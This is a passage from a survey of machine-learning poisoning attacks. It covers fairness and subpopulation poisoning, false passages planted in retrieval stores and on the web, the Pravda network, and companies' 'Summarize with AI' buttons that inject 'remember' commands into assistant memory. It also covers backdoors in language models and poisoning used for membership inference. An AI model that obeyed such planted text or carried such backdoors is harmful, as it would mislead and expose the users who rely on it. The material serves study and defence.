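Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) described one of the first attacks of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*. They started with mislabeled training examples and adjusted the features of each one step by step, in whatever direction made the trained model reject more of the disadvantaged group and accept more of the advantaged one. They tested the attack on artificial data and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years.

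The attack widened the gap in favourable predictions on both datasets and affected accuracy less. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only as curves. On the artificial data, the attack did the most damage where the groups already differed most. An ordinary poisoning attack on COMPAS, designed only to cause errors, affected fairness much less. The attacker did not need access to the real model, because poison designed on a substitute also worked. However, once the poison exceeded about 20 per cent of the data, this version of the attack became erratic and sometimes reduced accuracy enough to be obvious. It also had less effect on decision trees and random forests than on models similar to the substitute.

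In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) added two methods and tested them on three public datasets (COMPAS, German Credit and Drug Consumption), with gender as the protected trait.

The anchoring attack picks a real person from the disadvantaged group with a favourable label and surrounds that person's record with near-copies labelled unfavourable. It does the reverse for the advantaged group. The decision boundary shifts to fit the copies, and real people with similar records end up on the wrong side. The influence attack instead calculates which poison will most increase a combined target:

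$$L_{adv} = \ell_{acc} + \lambda\,\ell_{fairness}$$

The first term is the model's error, and the second measures how closely a person's group predicts their position relative to the boundary. A larger $\lambda$ directs more of the attack at fairness. In both attacks, the poison must also pass a filter that removes unusual records.

The influence attack did the most harm to fairness, and the anchoring attack was subtler and faster to compute. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest two motives. One attacker might want to profit from biased decisions, for instance on loans. Another, with no interest in any individual decision, might want a government agency's model to look unfair so that people stop trusting it.

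Mehrabi and colleagues also present their results as graphs, but Chan and Tong (2025) re-tested the anchoring attack and published the numbers in *Adversarial Bias*. For each test, they generated 100 sets of poisoned data and kept either the set that best preserved accuracy or the one that caused the most unfairness. They compared these with their own attack, which relabels real records whose predicted outcome does not match their group so that group and outcome coincide. Each cell in the table gives the change in statistical parity difference, then the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

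| Dataset | Anchoring, kept for accuracy | Anchoring, kept for unfairness | Chan and Tong's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | −1.3, +2.5 | +37.2, −6.5 | +78.2, −23.5 |
| Drug Consumption | +18.4, −5.7 | +38.5, −14.5 | +78.7, −24.4 |
| COMPAS | +15.5, −0.3 | +60.8, −13.4 | +76.8, −28.1 |

The COMPAS result in the first column is the best example of a hidden attack, since it added 15.5 points of disparity and barely reduced accuracy. Chan and Tong's own attack is far stronger but hard to call stealthy, because it reduced accuracy by 4 to 42 points across four types of model, which any developer with clean test data would notice.

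All these figures are also for an attacker who adds as many records as the clean dataset contains, and so supplies half of the training data. By contrast, 1 per cent of files was enough to plant a backdoor in a malware detector. The anchoring attack's effect also depends on the type of model. With decision trees and with classifiers that copy the nearest examples, even the version of the attack kept for unfairness changed the parity difference by between −8 and +4 points.

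Chan and Tong also prove that enough poison can make a naive Bayes classifier decide by group alone. As with the spam filter, the effect can be calculated from the proportions in the training data. Suppose a lender's data has 500 approved and 500 rejected applications, and group A makes up 60 per cent of the approvals and 40 per cent of the rejections. Belonging to group A then adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to an applicant's score. An attacker adds 500 approved applications from group A and 500 rejected ones from group B. Group A now makes up 80 per cent of approvals and 20 per cent of rejections, and membership adds ln 4 = 1.39. If the attacker keeps adding such applications and varies their other details at random, those details gradually lose their influence while the group's keeps growing.

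### Subpopulation poisoning

Subpopulation poisoning is meant to lower a model's accuracy on one group without changing its accuracy on everyone else. It is targeted poisoning without a trigger, so it affects ordinary inputs from members of the group whom the attacker has never seen.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple method in which the attacker collects examples from a group, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data. The attacker can define the group by known traits, such as race, age and education, or use a program to find clusters of examples that a model like the target represents in similar ways.

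Jagielski and colleagues tested the first approach on UCI Adult, where a model predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and on UTKFace, where a model classified gender. They added two poisoned examples for every genuine one in the targeted group. On UCI Adult, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent. On UTKFace, it fell from 100 to 60 per cent for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, and by 15.2 percentage points for white people aged 30 to 45. The UTKFace model received only pixels, so it had learned to distinguish these groups without anyone labelling them.

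An attacker could expect to do less damage than the worst cases suggest. The largest loss on UTKFace was exactly 40 points at all three amounts of poison, as could happen if the test data held only five or ten people from that group. Choosing the hardest-hit group after the experiment also tends to pick groups that did badly by chance. At the highest amount of poison, the ten hardest-hit groups lost an average of 14.4 points on UTKFace and 16 on UCI Adult.

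Clusters were usually easier to attack than groups defined by traits. With a larger network on UTKFace, an average of 38 poisoned images, about 0.5 per cent of the 7,000 clean training images, cut accuracy by 38.5 percentage points in the five hardest-hit clusters. Accuracy outside the target cluster fell by 2.9 points. With smaller models, it fell by 0.3 points on UTKFace and 1.4 points on UCI Adult.

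A small amount of poison is enough because it has to outweigh only the genuine examples from the same group. Jagielski and colleagues prove a version of this for models that make a separate decision for each group. If the smallest group makes up 1 per cent of 10,000 training examples, fewer than 200 poisoned examples are almost certainly enough to change the model's decision for that group. Real models don't separate groups so neatly, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirmed with stronger attacks that groups in the UCI Adult dataset differ widely in how easy they are to poison.

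Two defences that discard suspicious training examples gave mixed results. In one UTKFace cluster, a defence called TRIM removed the whole 48-point loss, but in another the loss was 26 points with TRIM and 24 without it. The proof covers only automatic defences. A carefully labelled test set that includes the targeted group could reveal the attack, but someone would have to think of that group in advance.

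### When a fairness constraint helps the poisoner

Developers can train a model under a fairness constraint, for example by requiring its equalised odds gap on the training data to stay below a limit. This protects small groups from being ignored, but it also gives each example from a small group, including any poisoned one, more influence on the model.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 qualified applicants from a large group and 100 from a small one, and an attacker adds 100 misleading examples labelled as qualified applicants from the small group. A model with no fairness constraint can misclassify all the poisoned examples with little loss of overall accuracy, because they are a small part of the training set. But its measured error rate on qualified applicants from the small group is then at least 50 per cent. A model that must have equal error rates for both groups has to either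 fit the poisoned examples or make many more mistakes on the large group.

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found this effect on COMPAS, with race as the protected trait. Their attacker could add examples equal to 10 per cent of the clean data. In the more restricted version, the attacker chose real examples and kept their original labels. The table gives the equalised odds gap on clean test data, in percentage points.

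| Limit on the gap in training | No attack | Random extra examples | Chosen examples, true labels | Chosen examples, some labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 19 | 26 | 28 |
| 10 points | 11 | 8 | 29 | 28 |
| 1 point | 6 | 11 | 37 | 39 |
| 0 | 7 | 13 | 53 | 55 |

The strictest constraint produced the most unfair model. The attacker placed most of the poison in the smallest category, Black defendants with the less common label. The constrained models lost accuracy mainly on the white majority, while the unconstrained model lost more on the minority. With twice as much poison, the constrained models were hardly more accurate than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

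The comparison favours the unconstrained model somewhat, because Chang and colleagues attacked it with poison designed only to reduce accuracy. When they attacked the constrained models the same way, with true labels, the gaps were 19, 30 and 27 points, close to the unconstrained model's 26. They had also moved the hardest examples out of the clean training and test data and made them available to the attacker, so the clean models looked better than they would have on the full dataset.

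These results are a poor reason to abandon fairness constraints. Every constrained model was fairer than the unconstrained one when there was no attack or the extra data was random. Even under the tailored attack, the model with the 10-point limit was about as fair as the unconstrained model. A loose constraint may therefore be a reasonable compromise where outsiders can add training data.

A similar conflict appears at deployment. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found that training face classifiers to treat groups more equally moved the average photograph closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller change can flip the answer. This training can therefore make the model easier to fool overall.

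Adding a separate defence for each problem may not resolve these conflicts. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for testing defences together, including ones against poisoning, altered inputs and unfairness. They ran 11 published tools in about 700 combinations and found new cases in which one defence weakened another. The outcome depended on the stage at which the developer applied each tool and on the order of tools within a stage.

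## Altered web pages, retrieval stores and assistant memories

An attacker can change a language model's answers without changing its weights by altering the material it reads while answering, such as web pages, a company's documents or notes from earlier conversations. Much of the literature calls this poisoning, but the attack does not fit the definition given at the start because it leaves the training untouched. It also differs from padding an essay or exaggerating in a product description, because the attacker plants the text once and it can then affect many questions from people the attacker never meets.

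### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a model text from outside its training. A typical system works in four steps:

1. The operator splits documents into short passages. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns the question into a list of numbers too.
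3. The retriever compares the question's list with the passages' lists and picks the closest few.
4. The system gives the model these passages together with the question, and the model writes an answer.

A chatbot with web search does much the same, except that a search engine finds the pages.

In the notation used earlier, $D$ is the training data and $P$ is what the attacker adds. Let $K$ be the store of passages and $R(x, K)$ the passages retrieved for a question $x$. The model's score for the attacker's preferred answer is $s_D(x, R(x, K))$. The two attacks change different parts of it:

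$$\text{poisoned training: } s_{D \cup P}(x, R(x, K)) \qquad \text{altered store: } s_D(x, R(x, K \cup P))$$

Deleting $P$ from the store undoes the second change immediately, but deleting it from the training data has no effect until somebody retrains the model.

The attacker exploits the model's tendency to give weight to a passage because the retriever chose it, even if the source is unreliable. Operators want some of this bias, since retrieval would be useless if the model ignored the passages. The risk grew when assistants began retrieving pages from the open web. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that older retrieval systems usually drew on small, vetted collections, while a web assistant has to weigh arbitrary pages and may confuse reliable information with jokes or rumours.

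Repetition makes the problem worse. If one report should triple the odds that a claim is true, five independent reports should multiply them by $3^5 = 243$, but five copies of one report should still only triple them. A model that can't distinguish copies from independent reports will be far too confident in the claim, and an attacker can make copies with almost no effort.

### Five false passages among millions

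Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured how few passages an attacker needs. They took 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets, chose a wrong answer to each question, and added five false passages per question to the store. In the main test, the attacker could not read the store or query the retriever or the model. An attack succeeded if the model's reply contained the chosen wrong answer. The table gives results for PaLM 2, a model Google has long since replaced.

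| Dataset | Genuine passages in the store | Success | Success when the system reworded the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 79% |

The rates for seven other models from the same period were between 88 and 98 per cent. The size of the store hardly matters, because a planted passage only has to match the question better than the genuine passages on the same subject. With a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded 94 to 100 per cent of the time. The attacker needs a certain number of texts rather than a certain share of the total, as with the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in pretraining.

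The set-up favours the attacker, however. The attacker planted five false passages and the retriever returned five, so the model usually received few others. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were false. The operator also instructed the model to answer from the passages. A success rate of 97 per cent therefore doesn't show that the model would choose a false passage over a true one.

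One of the defences, retrieving more passages, provided a more informative test. When the system retrieved 50 passages, at most five of them false, the attack on HotpotQA still succeeded 41 per cent of the time. That is a large drop, but a high rate given how few of the passages were false.

The other defences were less effective. Rewording the question before searching lowered success by 6 to 12 percentage points. A perplexity filter, meant to catch unnatural text, could not separate the planted passages from genuine ones because both were fluent. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing because each planted passage was worded differently. Two advanced retrieval systems, designed to make better use of relevant passages, still gave the attacker's answer 73 to 87 per cent of the time. The false passages were relevant, so a check on relevance would not exclude them.

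An operator might not notice the attack during ordinary use. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved planted passages for 0.3 per cent of them, and none of the answers changed. A later attack, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs only one planted passage per question.

### One page on the live web

A real attacker also has to get a search engine to return the page. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues tested this in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (October 2026), using data voids, which are topics with little or no reliable material online, such as the name of an invented food supplement. They created 56 such cases, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them.

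The planted content or a link to it appeared in 31 per cent of answers. The rate was 42 per cent for pages on sites with medium or high visibility, so it must have been much lower for pages on the least visible sites. Neither the choice of chatbot nor a sceptical tone in the question made a large difference. Only 27 per cent of the answers that used or cited the content included a warning.

These rates measure whether the content appeared, not whether the chatbot endorsed it or the user believed it. Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has led the user to look up the attacker's chosen term, for instance by recommending the supplement in a parents' forum. A general question about safe supplements would probably not lead to the planted page.

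### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some assistants keep notes between conversations. When a user states a preference or asks the assistant to remember something, the software saves a note outside the model and can supply it to the model in later conversations. The model treats the note as the user's own wish, so a false note can bias the assistant for months without changing the model's weights.

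In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using this feature to promote themselves through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary that also told the assistant to remember the company favourably.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and they came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One sold security products. Some prompts tried to save whole passages of marketing copy. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools that add such buttons to a website.

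Microsoft advises security teams to find more cases by searching for links to AI assistants whose prefilled text contains words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This is easy, but it misses prompts with other wording, and a search of email also misses buttons whose links nobody has emailed. The number of attempts could therefore be far higher than 50. The number of successes is unclear because Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or how many notes their assistants saved. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

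This attack begins as a prompt injection, since the company's text contains a command. A common defence separates the user's instructions from outside text, but here the command arrives in the user's own input box, so the software would have to treat prefilled text as outside text too. Once the assistant has saved the note, the effect resembles a product preference planted in pretraining, except that it reaches only one user. That user can remove it by deleting the note, but must first suspect a problem, perhaps weeks after clicking a button that seemed to work normally.

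### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planted web text is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to a company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company in July 2025.

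NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested ten chatbots for *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims in about a third of answers. NewsGuard also noted that one of the network's English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, which suggests that the network may be writing for software instead of people.

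*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025) tested four chatbots in April 2025 and found a much lower rate.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, with no results by name | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malicious version | 13 yes-or-no questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on well-known claims and 5 on obscure ones |
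| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The questions probably account for much of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written to elicit misinformation, and some of these included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 150 were replies to these malicious prompts, and 151 of the 450 repeated a false claim. Depending on how many of those 151 were replies to malicious prompts, the rate for the neutral and leading questions could be anywhere from almost zero to 50 per cent.

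Leading questions also affect the answers. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to the network. The delay between the two tests may also have helped, because by April the chatbots could find NewsGuard's explanation of why the claim was false.

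The two studies agree more closely on how often chatbots linked to the network. In the Harvard study, all 34 links came from the ten questions on narrower claims, where they appeared in 11 per cent of answers. Copilot supplied 28 of them, so about 27 per cent of its answers contained one, while ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to the network. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim, but ten others described reports on the matter as conflicting.

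Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of the web with text meant to influence language models. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links on all kinds of questions, including those on widely covered claims. This argument is weak against grooming through training data, because false training text should also have the most influence when little true text contradicts it. A model influenced in training could also repeat false claims without linking to anything.

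A data void explains why a chatbot used a bad source, but it doesn't rule out an attack, because somebody may have filled the void on purpose, as Guerra and colleagues did. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely here, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject. That is a fair argument about the network's intent, but the effect could be the same, since a site that copies everything will also fill some voids.

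### Measurements from the second half of 2026

Later test results have varied just as widely. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test in which the broadcaster and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed that the claim was true. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims under a strict standard, which required an answer to correct the claim at the beginning, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

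The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) tested chatbots on topics chosen for having little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 per cent. These results and NPR's can both be right if chatbots handle false claims well only when they can find a correction.

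A measured failure rate can depend as much on the definition of failure as on the topic. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one answer in six supported the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 per cent refuted them. The failure rate is about 17 per cent if only the first group counts as failures, and about 48 per cent if the second group does too.

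None of these rates describes ordinary use, because the testers chose questions about known falsehoods. NPR also found that the chatbots challenged false claims more often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines show above their results did worse than the links.

### Did the claim come from training or from live search?

An answer alone may not show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it online. A link suggests that the chatbot found the claim online, but the chatbot could have learned it in training and then searched for support. An answer without links could still rely on a page the chatbot read online. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, and NewsGuard describes both routes without separating them, so neither study can show how much the network influenced training.

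Asking the same question with search turned off would help.

| With search | Without search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim | Does not repeat it | The claim came from live search |
| Repeats the claim | Repeats it | The model learned the claim, or guessed from the question |
| Does not repeat it | Repeats it | Search corrected something the model had learned or guessed |

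To rule out guessing, a tester can add similar claims that nobody has published. If the model accepts those as often, it is agreeing with the question and not recalling planted text. The tester should use an account with no saved memories and repeat each question, since answers vary. The tester can also check dates, since a claim that first appeared after the model's training data ended can't have come from that training.

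The distinction matters because each remedy covers only one route. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing the Pravda network's domains from the model's training data, but a chatbot built on the model could still find the same pages through search. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude, but blocking sites in search does not remove what the model has already learned from them. NewsGuard adds that the network keeps opening new domains and that its claims also appear on the sites it copies from.

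Training can also protect against false pages. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots may do much better on such questions when their training data includes fact-checking articles.

### What was altered, for how long and for whom

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue that the word "poisoning" is not enough to describe an attack, because it can refer to training data, a document store or an assistant's memory. They treat retrieval and memory as a separate stage from training and prompting. The table below sorts the attacks by what the attacker alters.

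| What the attacker alters | How long the effect lasts | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| A single input, such as an essay | One decision | Whoever relies on that decision |
| A public web page | Until the page changes or search engines stop returning it | Anyone whose question leads to the page |
| An organisation's document store | Until somebody deletes the text | Everyone who asks that system about the subject |
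| An assistant's memory | Until somebody deletes the note | Usually one user |
| Training data or weights | Until the developer repairs or replaces the model | Potentially every user of the model and of others built from it |

In the three middle rows, the attack persists, as poisoning does, but the defender can undo the damage without retraining. The attacker also depends on the finished model's existing bias toward relying on stored text. A model that weighed its sources better would resist these attacks even before anyone found the planted text.

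One page can belong in two rows, because a chatbot may retrieve it today and a developer may collect it to train the next model. Taking the page down would then stop its effect on the chatbot but not on the next model.

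## Which security properties each attack compromises

An attacker can get the same wrong answer from a model by exploiting a bias, poisoning its training or altering what it reads, but each method compromises different things. The table compares five attacks by how they affect the training data, the weights, individual outputs, the service other people receive, and secrets such as training records or private messages.

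| Attack | Training data | Weights | Individual outputs | Service to others | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment-time bias attack | Intact | Intact | Wrong on the attacker's inputs | Usually intact | Mostly safe |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong on many inputs | Degraded | Can become easier to extract |
| Targeted poisoning | Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong on chosen inputs or a chosen group | Intact outside the target | Can become easier to extract |
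| Backdoor | Usually corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong when the trigger appears | Usually intact | At risk if the planted rule leaks them |
| Altered retrieval store | Intact | Intact | Wrong on questions that retrieve the planted text | Wrong on that subject for everyone | At risk if the text contains a command |

In the Cylance attack, researchers added strings from a game to malware and left the detector's training data unchanged. A false passage in a company's document store is also outside the training data, unless a developer later collects it for training. By contrast, the dictionary attack put harmful emails into a spam filter's training set, and subpopulation poisoning put wrongly labelled records into census data. A backdoor usually corrupts the training data too, even when every label is correct, as with the harmless programs that carried a trigger. But an attacker who supplies doctored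 weights leaves the victim's own data clean.

Padding a spam message does not change the weight the filter gives to any word, and planting a web page does not change the chatbot that reads it. Poisoning does change the model. The dictionary attack raised the spam scores of ordinary words, subpopulation poisoning changed a model's decisions about one group, and language models learned a new rule from 250 documents. The attackers did not break into the file that holds the weights in any of these cases. The training program ran correctly on bad data, so a check that the file had not changed since training would find nothing wrong.

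All five attacks make individual outputs wrong, but they affect different inputs. A bias attack affects only the inputs that the attacker edits or selects, such as a padded essay. The dictionary attack caused errors on all kinds of ordinary mail, while the focused attack targeted a single message. The backdoored malware detectors failed on files with the trigger, and a planted passage affects any question similar enough to it for the retriever to return it.

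A bias attack usually doesn't disrupt service for other people, since padding a spam message doesn't change the scores of their mail. The dictionary attack, which poisons a spam filter's training data, blocked much of the victim's legitimate mail. Subpopulation poisoning did little harm outside the targeted cluster, and the malware backdoor hardly changed accuracy on ordinary files. The false passages in the retrieval experiment didn't change answers to unrelated questions, but anyone who asked a targeted question could get the false answer.

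Whether an attack exposes confidential information depends more on the attacker's aim than on the type of attack. A search for biases mostly reveals how a model behaves. Poisoning can make training records easier to identify, whether the attacker is after one record or all of them. Some backdoors planted during pretraining made models repeat private text from the prompt. A false fact planted in a document store reveals nothing confidential, but an attacker might instead plant a command for the model to disclose information. Vassilev and colleagues list this kind of prompt injection under integrity, availability and privacy.

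### Integrity of the outputs and integrity of the model

A deployment-time bias attack compromises the integrity of a model's output but leaves the data and weights unchanged. In traditional computer security, data has integrity if nobody has changed it without permission. A spammer who exploits a filter's bias doesn't violate integrity in this sense, because the spammer is free to send an email and the filter adds up its words as it should. The output still loses its integrity, because the filter is meant to stop advertisements and the spammer has made it deliver one.

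Unlike exploiting a bias, poisoning compromises the integrity of the training data first, then that of the model trained on them, and only later that of the outputs. Months may pass between the poisoning and its effect on the outputs, and a backdoored model may never give the attacker's answer if the trigger never appears. The model's integrity is still compromised, because the attacker has chosen part of its behavior. A model with a bias that nobody has exploited is vulnerable but has not yet been attacked.

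A model's bias often comes from skewed training data. Unlike poisoned data, a skewed sample results from a fault in how someone collected the data, and nobody introduced it to control the model. This distinction helps a developer decide whether to look for an intruder.

A backdoor attacker usually compromises the data or model during training, then an individual input at deployment. The second step can require no action from the attacker, as with the agents whose trigger was an ordinary file path.

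Poisoning and some backdoors can also harm availability. Training on the 250 documents made models write gibberish after a trigger, which makes them useless to anyone whose text contains it. An attacker who could get the trigger into other people's prompts could deny them service.

Some attacks on deployed models also damage availability, but they don't depend on a bias. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which need only the ability to query the model. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that takes longer to analyse pictures than text. Someone who sends it a flood of pictures could delay everybody's mail even if the filter classified every message correctly. Barreno and colleagues found few such attacks aimed at the learning part of a system, and suspected that an attacker who can't influence training has easier ways to disrupt a service.

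### One poisoned filter under four definitions

Researchers agree on the words "integrity" and "availability" but not on where one ends and the other begins. Four definitions illustrate the range:

- Barreno and colleagues look at the type of error. A missed attack violates integrity, because something harmful has reached what the system protects. A blocked legitimate item usually violates availability, because it interferes with normal use.
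- Biggio and Roli look at whether normal operation survives. An attacker who evades detection while the system otherwise works violates integrity, and one who takes away functions that legitimate users rely on violates availability.
- Vassilev and colleagues define availability as timely and reliable access to the service, and integrity by whether the wrong output suits the attacker. Their index lists poisoning under both, with separate entries for different types.
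- Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from March, mark data poisoning as an attack on integrity only. They reserve availability for attacks such as denial of service and the exhaustion of computing resources.

Under the first definition, the contractor who poisons a client's spam filter so that it blocks a rival's bid is attacking availability, since the filter has blocked a legitimate message. Barreno and colleagues use almost the same example, a filter mis-trained to block one particular message.

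The second definition gives no clear answer. The filter still works for nearly all mail, which suggests an integrity violation, but the contractor has not evaded the filter, and the client has lost a message the system should have delivered. Under the third definition, the bid's disappearance suits the attacker, and the index lists targeted poisoning only under integrity. But the attack emails were also correctly labeled, and the index lists clean-label poisoning under both properties. Under the fourth definition, the attack violates integrity, as all data poisoning does.

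Changing the contractor's aim changes the labels again. The table compares the blocked bid with two other ways of poisoning the same filter.

| Effect of the poison | Barreno and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Vassilev and colleagues | Wang and Luan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advertisement gets through | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| One rival's bid disappears | Availability | Unclear | Integrity as targeted poisoning, either as clean-label | Integrity |
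| Much legitimate mail disappears | Availability | Availability | Availability as data poisoning, either as clean-label | Integrity |

The definitions agree only on the first row. Barreno and colleagues describe how a spammer might achieve that result without changing any labels. The spammer first sends a harmless message made by rearranging the words of a planned advertisement. A filter that only counts words can't distinguish the two, so after it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it is more likely to let the advertisement through.

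Other papers distinguish integrity from availability differently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Biggio and Roli co-wrote, assigns indiscriminate poisoning to availability, and targeted poisoning and backdoors to integrity, which would make the lost bid an integrity violation. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) defines an availability violation as one that causes both many missed attacks and many false alarms. The dictionary attack does not quite fit this definition, because it increased false alarms but reduced missed spam.

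*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) defines an integrity attack as one that induces outputs of the attacker's choosing, but classifies it as an availability attack if the attacker aims to deny people meaningful outputs. Under this definition, the backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is an availability attack, although NIST's index lists backdoors under integrity and, for generative models, privacy.

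Each approach has a weakness. The error-based definition was made for systems that separate harmful items from harmless ones. It fits a grader poorly, because an undeserved top mark is neither a missed attack nor a blocked user. Classifying attacks by whether normal operation survives is difficult because disruption is a matter of degree. The filter poisoned with an English dictionary still delivered most legitimate mail, which some users might tolerate for a while. Sorting by type of attack is simple, but it hides differences in effect, since a targeted attack can either let something in or keep something out.

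Much of the disagreement about which security property each attack compromises is over terminology. Whatever an incident report calls the property, it is more useful if it states which errors increased and whom they harmed.

Who trains the model also affects which kinds of damage are practical. Cinà and colleagues point out that indiscriminate poisoning would not work for an outside company hired to train a model, because the customer would test the model's accuracy and reject it. They describe an alternative called sponge poisoning, which makes the finished model slower instead of less accurate and so attacks availability under almost any definition.

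### How poisoning can expose training data

In 2022, Cinà and colleagues wrote that they knew of no poisoning attack on privacy. That same year, *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues) showed that an attacker who can add data to a training set can use that access to learn about other people's data in it.

Membership inference is an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on patients in a certain medical trial, membership reveals something about a person's diagnosis. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, but for most records the difference is too small to be useful.

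The attacker wants the original record's presence in the training data to make as much difference as possible. Just adding copies of the record would not help, because the model would then fit it well whether or not the original was there. The simplest case is a classifier that finds the three most similar training examples and takes a majority vote of their labels. Suppose the attacker adds two copies of the record, one with the right label and one with a wrong label, and a slightly altered third copy with the same wrong label.

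- If the original is in the training data, the three closest examples are the original and the two exact copies. The vote is two to one for the right label.
- If the original is absent, the three closest are the attacker's own examples. The vote is two to one for the wrong label.

The attacker then queries the classifier on the record, and the output reveals the secret. This always works if no other training example is closer to the record than the altered copy.

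Mislabelled copies have a similar effect on a neural network, although it has no such exact tie to break. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For one picture of a ship, an unpoisoned network was at least 99.98 per cent confident of "ship" whether or not it had trained on the picture. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, the network's confidence in "ship" was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent if it had also trained on the original, and at most 2.4 per cent if it had not. Any confidence above 2.4 per cent therefore showed that the original was in the training data.

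The table gives the main results. The first three rows concern membership, and the last concerns a secret six-digit number that researchers hid in a language model's training text.

| Measure | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Members identified, with one false accusation per 1,000 non-members | 7% | 59% (8 copies) |
| The same, for the 5% of pictures hardest to identify | 0.1% | 43% (4 copies) |
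| Non-members falsely accused when half the members are identified | 24% | 0.05% |
| Median guesses needed to find the secret number | 9,018 | 230 (64 sentences) |

The third row best shows how much poisoning helps the attacker in practice. Suppose an attacker suspects that 10,100 people were in a dataset, and 100 of them really were. To find 50 of those 100, the attacker would wrongly accuse about 2,400 other people without poisoning, but only about five with it.

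The second row is more worrying for individuals. In an unpoisoned model, unusual records are the easiest to identify, so ordinary records have some protection. An attacker can remove much of that protection by adding mislabelled copies of an ordinary record to the training data, which makes the original look like an exception.

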